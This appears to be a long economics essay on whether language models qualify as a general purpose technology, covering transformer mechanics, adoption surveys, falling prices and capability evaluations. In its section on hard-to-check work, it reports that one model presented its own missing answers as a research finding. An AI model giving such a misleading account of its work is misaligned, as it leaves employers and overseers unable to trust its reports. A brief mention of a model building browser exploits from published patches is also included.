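Bekar and colleagues argue that historians can prove that a technology is general purpose but usually can't prove that it isn't. They compare the claim that a technology is general purpose to "Angels exist", an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Finding one angel would prove that angels exist, but a failed search would not disprove it. So in practice, the burden of proof should fall on whoever says that a technology qualifies.

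Growth theorists need some way to represent technology as more than a single number, and Bekar and colleagues know of no better candidate than the general purpose technology. This practical argument is their best defence of the concept. They concede that economic historians may have no use for it.

### Recognising one in advance

General purpose technologies are much easier to identify after they have spread. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer clearly wasn't one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but they can't say exactly when it became one. People recognised the potential of biotechnology early, whereas the wide use of computers and the internet came as a surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread widely.

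Early growth models avoided this problem by assuming that everyone recognises the technology on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. Some later models let a candidate fail if firms don't develop enough technologies to support it. Even these are little help in predicting which real candidates will succeed. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that economic models offer little insight into when the next big idea will come. The models are more useful once the idea has arrived, for explaining which firms adopt it and why.

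Governments can't always wait that long. Cave and colleagues note that a technology may look narrow at first, and that its origins in one industry can constrain or distort its development for everyone else. It makes more sense to call a young technology a candidate and report the evidence on each test separately than to declare whether it qualifies.

### When the need comes first

Bresnahan and Yin start from demand, arguing that a technology becomes general purpose by meeting a widespread need, often one that is holding back the whole economy. Before steam, growth was limited by the power available from muscle, wind and water. In rich countries over the last half century, many people have worked in offices, buying, selling or making decisions, and firms have wanted to automate that work. They think the "information age" would be better named after the automation of white-collar work.

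A need can exist before anyone knows which technology will meet it. Bresnahan and Yin therefore distinguish a broad technological opportunity, which firms could develop in different directions, from the particular technology that the market adopts. In computing, mainframes, minicomputers and workstations were different ways to exploit the same opportunity. In transport, the car had the flexibility of the horse and, like the railway, did not depend on muscle power, so it suited a very large number of people whom neither horses nor railways had served well.

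On this view, generality depends on the economy as well as on the device. A computer would have had far fewer uses in an economy of small farms and workshops. Economists can therefore look in advance for a costly limit that many industries share. But this is a rough guide, because limits are easier to identify once something has removed them, and a need doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way to meet it.

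### One technology or a constellation

Semiconductors show how Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's single technology differs from Perez's constellation of technologies. They pass the three tests on their own, but for Perez they are only the key input of the ICT revolution. Nuvolari divides that revolution's technologies into semiconductors, computers, software and networking equipment, and argues that advances in each depended on and encouraged advances in the others. Perez would add the techno-economic paradigm that formed around them.

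Bekar and colleagues narrow the gap between the two concepts by allowing a general purpose technology to be a "closely related group of technologies" and requiring it to develop alongside others that support it. But they reject the techno-economic paradigm as a basis for mathematical models because it "includes far too much". They treat the way firms organise themselves around electricity as a consequence to study, while Perez considers a new common sense about organisation part of what makes the change a revolution.

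A general purpose technology can fall outside all of Perez's revolutions. The three-masted ship meets Bekar and colleagues' criteria but appeared about three centuries before the first revolution on her list. A revolution can also include technologies that are not general purpose. Refrigerators belonged to the age of mass production, but few industries built new products around them.

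## What exactly is being tested: the transformer, language models or AI as a whole

Before economists can apply the three tests to AI, they have to decide which technology they are testing. The transformer is a design for neural networks. Language models are products, most of which use that design. AI is a much wider field that also includes the software behind fraud checks and shopping recommendations. *AI and the Economy* uses the term broadly, describing AI as capital, labour, infrastructure, a general purpose technology and an emerging economic institution at the same time.

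### How a transformer works

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each piece an identification number. The model then converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the token might mean. The vector for "bat" may at first have features related to both sport and animals.

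The attention step adjusts each vector in light of the other tokens. The model multiplies every token's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which gives three new vectors. The query represents what would be relevant to the token, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the others and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write this as:

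Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ is a table with a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose that in the sentence "Near the cave, a baseball player picked up a bat", three of the earlier words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "bat" after the division by √d, and ignore the rest. Suppose also that each value is a single number, with 1 for sport and −1 for animals.

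| Word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 |
| picked | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 |
| cave | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −1 |

The weighted average is 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58, so the model moves "bat" towards sport. In a real model the values are long vectors, and individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If d is 64, scores of 2, 1 and 0 come from raw scores of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, "baseball" would get more than 99.9 percent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights make a model hard to train, because small adjustments then have almost no effect.

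A transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, so that one can track grammar, for example, while another tracks the topic. A feed-forward layer, which is a small neural network, then processes each token's vector separately. In the original design, this layer expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative numbers to zero, and compresses the result back to 512.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each combining attention and feed-forward layers. The original transformer had six blocks in each of its two halves, while Baily and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 32. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so the model also needs information about each token's position.

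After the last block, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. It usually does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. A mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so the program can train the model on every position in a document at once without revealing the tokens it has to predict.

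Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation. It improved on earlier recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size, so they are slow to train and tend to lose details from early chapters by the end of a novel. The larger transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier system at translating English into German, using about 30 percent as much computation.

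Next-token prediction became much more useful later, when developers used it to train transformers on huge amounts of unlabelled text. Keller and Eisenmann describe the surprising finding that models trained on this one objective could do a wide range of other tasks. Developers now train these models further by rewarding them for following instructions, giving answers that people prefer or solving problems correctly.

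### Text, proteins and robot arms

A transformer can process anything that developers can cut into pieces and represent as vectors, because nothing in the attention formula refers to words. Computer code is already text, and developers can split an image into a sequence of small patches. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful language models also convert audio and video into tokens.

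A protein is a chain of amino acids, so it is already divided into pieces. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes ESM3, a protein model with up to 100 billion parameters that handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. For a robot arm, engineers can divide each joint's range of movement into numbered steps, so that a command becomes a short series of tokens. The model can produce these tokens after processing the camera images and an instruction.

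But models that share a design are still different products. A model trained only on proteins can't draft a contract, just as a motor built into a sewing machine can't drive a tram. The transformer could therefore be very general even if every model built with it were narrow.

### What is the generic function?

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attributed the wide use of general purpose technologies to the generic function each performs, such as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and binary logic for the chip. An obvious candidate for language models is predicting the next element of a sequence from its context.

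Token prediction resembles binary logic more than rotary motion. A mill owner could use rotary motion directly, because a loom needs something to turn it. Hardly anyone wants a single logical operation or a single token. They become useful when engineers combine many operations into a spreadsheet, or many tokens into a translation or a program. But a chip gives the same correct result every time, while a prediction may be wrong. Users of language models therefore have to check the output or limit themselves to tasks where mistakes do little harm, which buyers of chips seldom had to do.

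"Next" is too narrow, though, because ESM3 learns by filling in hidden parts of a protein and can use what comes after a gap as well as what comes before. "Predicting missing elements from context" would cover both kinds of model, but it describes their early training better than the finished product. Once developers have rewarded a model for correct answers, its next token is no longer simply the one most likely to follow in ordinary text. "Producing a suitable sequence from context" may be closer to what customers pay for, but it is vague enough to also describe office work done by people.

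Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "prediction" much more broadly, to mean using information you have to produce information you don't. A bank that estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent makes a prediction in this sense, even though it isn't continuing a sequence. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so firms use more of it and start to treat other problems as predictions too. For example, programmers once tried to do translation with rules of grammar, but now treat it as prediction.

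The broad sense fits machine learning as a whole, and the narrow one fits language models. Neither describes the transformer, whose basic operation is to let each element of a sequence use information from the others. The broad sense also needs a limit, because it would include a pocket calculator, which produces information its owner didn't have. Restricting it to uncertain answers that a program has learned from examples would exclude the calculator, but the category would still be much less specific than rotary motion.

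### Can engineers replace the transformer?

One objection to calling the transformer a general purpose technology is that it is only a component that engineers may replace. They have good reason to try. Full attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also has to store keys and values for every token it has processed.

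State-space models avoid this by again using a running summary of fixed size, with better rules for what to keep. Their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the model can't go back to an individual earlier token, which matters if the user wants an exact figure from page 3 of a contract. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), well-known designs without attention, such as Mamba and RWKV, have stayed below 15 billion parameters.

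Hybrids have been more successful. They keep full attention in some layers and use a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest. Jamba, for example, has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Recent open models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3, are also hybrids. In some of them, the other layers still use attention but restrict it to nearby tokens, which modifies the transformer rather than replacing it.

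*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) surveys 59 releases from 14 model families and compares 11 of the strongest open models. It found that hybrids are becoming more common and no single design has won, but the strong models could still retrieve individual tokens. It also describes how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing the attention layers it depends on least. So engineers can already remove much of a model's full attention, but apparently not all of it without losing something valuable. The survey covers only models whose designs are public, and some developers don't publish theirs.

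Diffusion models, a different kind of alternative, start with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and improve many positions at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mercury 3, a commercial diffusion model, produces over 1,000 tokens a second. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) places it level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's low- and mid-tier models.

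Kuleshov and colleagues point out that diffusion is a way to train and run a network, not a design for one, and many diffusion models are transformers. Google made its Gemma Diffusion model by continuing to train an existing left-to-right model. Diffusion is therefore not evidence against the transformer, but it is a better argument against defining the generic function as *next*-token prediction.

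Diffusion language models have not yet reached the scale of the leading left-to-right models. An early study found that they needed 16 times as much training computation to reach the same accuracy. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) substantially lowers that figure.

The objection is therefore partly right. The transformer has no complete substitute at the largest scale, but engineers have replaced enough of it that whether a model counts as a transformer is becoming a matter of degree. Keller and Eisenmann's claim that it underpins all modern language models still holds, as long as hybrids count as transformers.

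A stronger reason to look beyond the transformer design is that most users would hardly notice if it changed, because their innovations depend on what the model can do rather than how it works. When power companies replaced steam engines with turbines, factories could keep their electric motors and the layouts they had built around them. Similarly, a law firm that has reorganised its work around a language model could keep most of those changes if the next version didn't use attention.

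The transformer is still important. Kuleshov and colleagues credit it with making large-scale training practical, because it could make full use of modern graphics chips and recurrent networks could not. Like the Corliss steam engine, it is an important version of a technology whose uses are wider than those of any one version.

### Machine learning before ChatGPT

Most of the earlier debate was about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis ran the most systematic test in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022; journal version 2023). They wanted a method that would work while a technology was still new, and patent citations take about a decade to accumulate. They used job advertisements instead, on the theory that firms have to look for skilled people before they can do much with a technology.

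Their data covered 202 million American job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. From these they compared 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging at some point since 1995, including robotics, blockchain and 3D printing. They used four measures:

- **Wide use:** how evenly the postings that mentioned a technology were spread across industries.
- **Continuing improvement:** the number of research jobs that mentioned it, and the share of all its postings that were for research.
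- **Innovation among users:** how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries.

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has the same share and 1 if a single industry has everything.

In 2019, machine learning had the most research jobs of any technology on the list, and those jobs were the most widely spread. It ranked only about fifth for breadth of use, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and an older approach to business software. In 2010, its job postings were too concentrated in a few industries for it to look like a candidate general purpose technology on that measure.

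Goldfarb and colleagues also had trouble separating machine learning from related technologies. In 2019, 54 percent of job postings for natural language processing and 36 percent of those for data science mentioned machine learning. They concluded that the likely general purpose technology was a cluster of data-related technologies that included machine learning.

The measures do pick up something real, because they correlated with patent-based measures and helped predict the values of those measures five years later. But they only rank technologies and set no threshold for qualifying, so the best of 21 candidates could still fall short of electricity. A research job that mentions machine learning may also involve using it without improving it. The data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so they show that machine learning was a promising candidate then but provide little evidence about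 language models.

### AI as a system

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* that a general purpose technology is the wrong model for AI. They think AI is closer to a large technical system, like the Internet, made up of algorithms, computing power and data that develop together. They accept that AI is important and leads users to innovate, but they think it fits each of the tests poorly.

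Bekar and colleagues distinguish between a technology having many uses and being widely used. In 2019, AI jobs appeared in every American sector studied, but made up only 2.4 percent of postings in the information sector and 0.1 percent in construction. In a Census Bureau survey for 2017, 2.8 percent of firms were using or testing machine learning.

On improvement, they argue that AI performs better because of joint advances in chips, data and algorithms, so it is hard to tell which of them improved. On innovation among users, they object that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg imagine one technology at the centre with many industries around it, whereas different industries want improvements to different parts of the AI system. Makers of self-driving cars want chips that use less power, while drug companies want more medical data and algorithms whose results can be explained. They add that AI can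 be used to search for new drugs or materials, which makes it partly an invention of a method of invention.

The paper's adoption figures are now far out of date, and so is its assumption that neural networks are mostly tied to one task, such as recognising images or playing a game. That assumption was reasonable when each firm had to train its own model for its own problem, but a single language model can now draft letters, summarise reports and write code.

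The argument about systems doesn't depend on those figures, and the journal version of *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2024) keeps it. Still, the argument doesn't exclude AI from being a general purpose technology, because very few technologies would qualify if being part of a system ruled them out. Economists count electricity as one, even though it needed generators, power lines and motors that developed together.

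The systems view is more useful as a warning against double counting. If a language model gets cheaper because chips got cheaper, an economist who attributes the whole gain to language models and then to semiconductors has counted it twice. The systems view also suggests that the externalities in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model could be worse for AI than for a simpler technology, because a chipmaker, a model developer and the firm that uses the model may each ignore how their research benefits the other two.

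### How the candidate changes the result

Baily and colleagues tested generative AI because they thought "AI" covered too many different things for a coherent discussion of productivity. By generative AI they meant systems that produce text, images, code and other content, a category that is somewhat wider than language models but overlaps heavily with them. The same evidence can support calling one of these candidates a general purpose technology without supporting the same claim about another.

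| | Transformer | Language models | Machine learning as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic function | Letting elements of a sequence draw on one another | Predicting or producing sequences from context | Prediction in the broad sense |
| Wide use | Wide, but mostly inside finished models | Depends on how many industries use the models, and how much | Widest, since it includes fraud checks and recommendations |
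| Continuing improvement | Cheaper attention, though hybrids may gradually replace it | Gains from design, training, data and chips together | Uneven, because its branches advance at different speeds |
| Innovation among users | Mainly among AI developers | New products and ways of working built around the models | Also includes specialised research tools such as protein models |

AI can easily seem to pass if the evidence for each test comes from a different technology. A writer could cite twenty years of recommendation software to show wide use, language models to show rapid improvement, and protein research to show innovation among users. Each piece of evidence might be sound, but together they wouldn't show that any single technology passes all three tests.

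Language models are the best of the three candidates to test. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model requires a technology to have identifiable producers who decide how much to spend on improving it, and customers who pay to use it. Language models have both, whereas anyone can copy the transformer from a published paper. Language models are also specific enough that they could fail the test, while machine learning is so broad that some part of it will nearly always be spreading or improving.

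## How widely language models are used and how fast they improve

"Wide use" of language models can mean exposure, adoption or depth of use. A job is exposed if a model could speed up some of its tasks. A firm has adopted the models if somebody there uses them for work. Depth of use is how much of the firm's work depends on them. The distinction matters for the pervasiveness test because, in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the producer earns more from better quality when its customers buy more. An industry that wants help with only a few emails a week therefore gives developers little reason to improve their models.

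### What the models could do

In 2023, when there was little adoption to measure, *GPTs are GPTs* forecast how exposed work was to language models. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations. Human reviewers and GPT-4 each judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for each task, with no loss of quality. The possible answers were no, yes with a chatbot alone, and yes but only with extra software built around the model.

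About 15 percent of tasks were exposed to a chatbot alone. With extra software, the share rose to 47 percent according to human labels and 56 percent according to GPT-4's. In the best-known results, around 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. In both of these figures, a task that needs extra software counts as half a task. For example, a job with twenty tasks, of which four suit a chatbot and six need extra software, would be 35 percent exposed.

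The range behind the compromise is very wide. On the human labels, 3 percent of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49 percent did once other tools were included, so most of the forecast was about products that nobody had built yet. The version that *Science* published in 2024 gave similar shares of jobs, 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent.

The labels are also less reliable than their agreement rate suggests. The human reviewers and GPT-4 agreed about direct exposure 81 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance, because each called only about 15 percent of tasks exposed. The correlation between their labels was just 0.22. They agreed much more about whole occupations, where errors on single tasks can cancel out. The reviewers mostly did not work in the jobs they were judging, and barbers were rated as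 reasonably exposed.

The forecast ranking of industries was largely right. It had information processing near the top and manufacturing, farming and mining near the bottom. In national survey data from the winter of 2025–26, reported in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead in AI use. Agriculture, transport and construction lag, and manufacturing is in the lower half.

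Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They use the models for reading the literature, writing and coding, among other things. Eloundou and her co-authors found less exposure in jobs that depend on science and critical thinking, another prediction that has aged badly. They probably underestimated how much of their week scientists spend on tasks such as reading, writing and coding.

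### What firms and workers report

Far fewer firms use AI than could use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was just over 21 percent, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed.

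Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest American employers used it, compared with more than a third of the largest, according to Poleg's charts of Census data. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the overall share using AI from 18 percent to 32 percent. The weighted figure is not the share of workers who use AI, because a company with 10,000 employees counts in full even if only its marketing department has tried a chatbot.

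Growth in businesses' use of AI is hard to track because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about "any business function", so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts now clearly counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025 under the old question. Under the new one, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

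This looks like a slowdown, though a few months of data are too little to be sure. Firms don't expect a surge. Between 20 and 23 percent told the Census Bureau they expected to be using AI within six months. These forecasts were too optimistic in 2023, but the Federal Reserve (2026) found that those from early 2025 were about right, and those from the end of 2025 also came close.

In November 2025, about 41 percent of people in the survey that Allen cites said they used generative AI for work, which is higher than even the employment-weighted share of firms that report using AI. Some employees probably use chatbots that their employers have not adopted or don't know about. The surveys also ask different questions of different people, which may explain part of the gap.

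In the European Union, 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Adoption varies widely by country. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives 42 percent for Denmark and 5.2 percent for Romania. Denmark's share rose by 14.5 percentage points in one year.

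These surveys mostly ask about AI rather than language models, so they are better evidence of how widely AI as a whole is used. The most common use among European firms was analyzing written language, at 11.8 percent. Both language models and some older programs are well suited to this. A more specific figure for individuals comes from data.europa.eu, which reports that roughly a fifth of Europeans aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work.

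### Fast adoption, mostly shallow use

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared how fast generative AI, personal computers and the internet spread, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. By late 2024, generative AI had spread faster overall than either of the other two. At work, it had spread about as fast as the personal computer.

The comparison with early personal computers slightly favours generative AI. Buyers of those computers had to pay for an expensive machine and learn to use it. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, most of its potential users already had a computer or a phone, an internet connection and years of practice with both. Perez would expect a late product in an established system to spread quickly, as radial tyres did. The speed of adoption is therefore partly due to the ICT revolution, and we can't use it to predict how much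 people will come to rely on the models.

Early household use was mostly light. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census survey, more than half of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The most common purpose was finding information, at 35 percent. About 21 percent mentioned help with work, and only 4.5 percent had used AI instead of hiring somebody.

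The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. This is much faster growth than surveys of firms show. It suggests that people who already use AI are using it more, although the measure also includes light use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe every evening.

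Historians can directly measure how deeply electricity was adopted by the share of installed horsepower that electric motors supplied. The equivalent for language models would be the share of an industry's work done with them. Adoption surveys don't measure that, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI once in the past two weeks.

If language models are used only lightly outside a few industries, those industries will determine what developers improve. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, expect something like this. They argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors that can use the most advanced models very profitably. They designed their test around eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and left out government, property and insurance.

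That forecast may be right, but it is only weak evidence against pervasiveness. The eleven fields already belong to different industries. Early integrated circuits didn't need customers in every industry either, because military orders paid for improvements that were later useful in cars and televisions. The case against pervasiveness would be stronger if the paying industries wanted improvements that were no use to anyone else.

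Language models meet the pervasiveness criterion for breadth of use. People use them in many industries and in most kinds of office work, and they could plausibly be useful wherever people write, read or program. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* also finds that generative AI appears to be pervasive, but notes that the evidence is early. Language models are used much less deeply than electricity was in 1930. Their depth of use is probably much closer to that of electricity in the 1890s, when factories were only starting to install motors.

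### Three answers about the price

The improvement test looks easier. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks, or standard AI tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, the price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

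Their main example is a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of them correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 700-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in eighteen months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given standard and about half as fast two years later, possibly because the first company to reach it can briefly charge extra.

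Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets much smaller figures from 21,024 posted prices. Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same product over time, a method that records no change when a developer releases a better model at the old price. Zhu therefore also estimated how prices moved at constant quality, using benchmark scores to measure quality. The table converts both authors' results into yearly changes.

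| What the price is for | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| The same model (Zhu) | About 10 percent lower |
| A model of constant quality (Zhu) | About 52 percent lower |
| The cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | About 92 percent lower |
| A completed task (Zhu) | No longer falling |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between typical prices and the lowest ones. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months benefits from the whole fall in price that Roodman and Bye found. But many customers stay with a familiar supplier or would have to retest their software before switching.

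Newer models often produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as the last row of the table reflects, and customers pay for every token. Zhu found that tokens per task grew faster than the price per token fell. A firm that is happy with last year's performance can buy it for much less, but a firm that always moves to the newest reasoning model may save nothing.

None of these rates is very precise. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate at constant quality changed by two thirds of its original value. Roodman and Bye also caution against reading their numbers as exact. A lower price may not reflect a lower cost if investors are covering some of the difference.

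Even Zhu's constant-quality figure is more than twice the yearly fall in computer prices that Jovanovic and Rousseau estimated. However, their estimate covers decades, while language models have been on sale for only about five years.

The comparison also helps address the double-counting problem that Vannuccini and Prytkova's work raises. Roodman and Bye find that AI has become cheaper about six times as fast as computing. Cheaper chips alone would therefore have cut the price of AI by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. The rest must come from better models, more efficient software, competition or thinner profit margins, so most of the improvement does not come from semiconductors.

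### Does a lower price bring in new users?

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, lower prices must attract more application sectors. Adoption has risen while prices have fallen, but much more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose by about a sixth between the winter of 2025–26 and the following spring. At Roodman and Bye's average rate, the price of a given level of performance would have fallen by about 70 percent over half a year.

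Few firms responded to the fall in price, probably because the price was already trivial next to wages. An accountant who asks ten difficult questions a day would have paid $3 a day at the January 2025 price and would now pay less than half a cent. Firms are more likely to be put off by the time it takes to learn the tool, check the answers and change how people work. Factories likewise did not install electric motors mainly to save on power.

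Price matters a lot for automated uses. A program that makes a million such requests would have cost $300,000 to run in January 2025 and would cost $400 now. Falling prices should therefore mainly bring in new uses, many of which will be at firms that the surveys already count as adopters.

Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI test in which researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built successful attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. Such attacks used to require a lot of skilled work or special access to the most advanced models. The price has now fallen far enough that more criminals could carry them out.

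Quality may matter as much as price. Epoch AI began to automate one routine chart-making task only when a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Better models and lower prices arrived together, so their effects can't be separated in the adoption figures. The link the theory requires is plausible and has some support, but it looks weak so far for firms as a whole.

### Longer tasks

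METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is usually the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

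A firm can't necessarily hand over a week of anyone's job to a model with a week-long horizon, because the model fails at half of the tasks of that length, and a failure may take a while to notice. Measurement is also getting harder. METR has added much longer tasks to its set, and for these it relies on estimates of how long people would take.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment on how much a better model helps its user. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the better researchers simply chose the better model.

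Models have also improved quickly at things that few customers would pay for. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models struggled to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, but six months later won over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. This is mildly reassuring, because developers may be training their models to pass commercially important benchmarks and have less reason to do so for a game.

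### Work that is hard to check

Most of these measures use tasks with a clear right answer, and so does much of the training. Developers can automatically reward a model for writing a program that runs or getting a sum right. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research question is much harder, because it may take a year to find out whether the question was good.

METR's update found the weakness this would predict. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

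In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results against the standard they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

The missing requirements were often the difficult ones, so this was not 65 percent of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who made that mistake would have to redo the work, and an employer who missed it might publish something false.

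A second round in November had the same outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

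These results are a useful correction to the benchmark scores, but they come from one small research organisation with high standards. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the models. Epoch AI had removed the basic chart-making task because a model could already do it, so models were already known to fail some of the remaining tasks.

In November, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, against 65 percent for the leaders in October. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a big improvement between versions released a short time apart. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 percent, even though it and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Progress on benchmarks therefore carries over to office work much more for some models than for others.

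### Limits on computing

Better models have so far depended on much more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

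Even the slower rate is hard to sustain. After three more years at that rate, each quarter's additions would be about sixteen times as large as they are now. The chips need fast memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Data centres need a lot of electricity and a connection to the grid, and a new power line can take longer to plan and build than the data centre it serves. More efficient chips ease the problem, but efficiency would have to improve very quickly to offset growth on this scale.

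A chip shortage would probably affect some kinds of improvement more than others. Existing abilities could keep getting cheaper for a while, because most of the fall in price has not come from cheaper computing. Larger training runs and the experiments researchers use to find better methods would be harder to replace. Heavy users might also face higher prices if demand for long, automated tasks grew faster than the supply of chips.

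So far, language models comfortably pass the test of continuing improvement, more so than electricity did. The main reason for doubt is that they have improved fastest in coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while many industries need judgement that nobody has yet found a good way to train.

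## Whether language models lead their users to innovate

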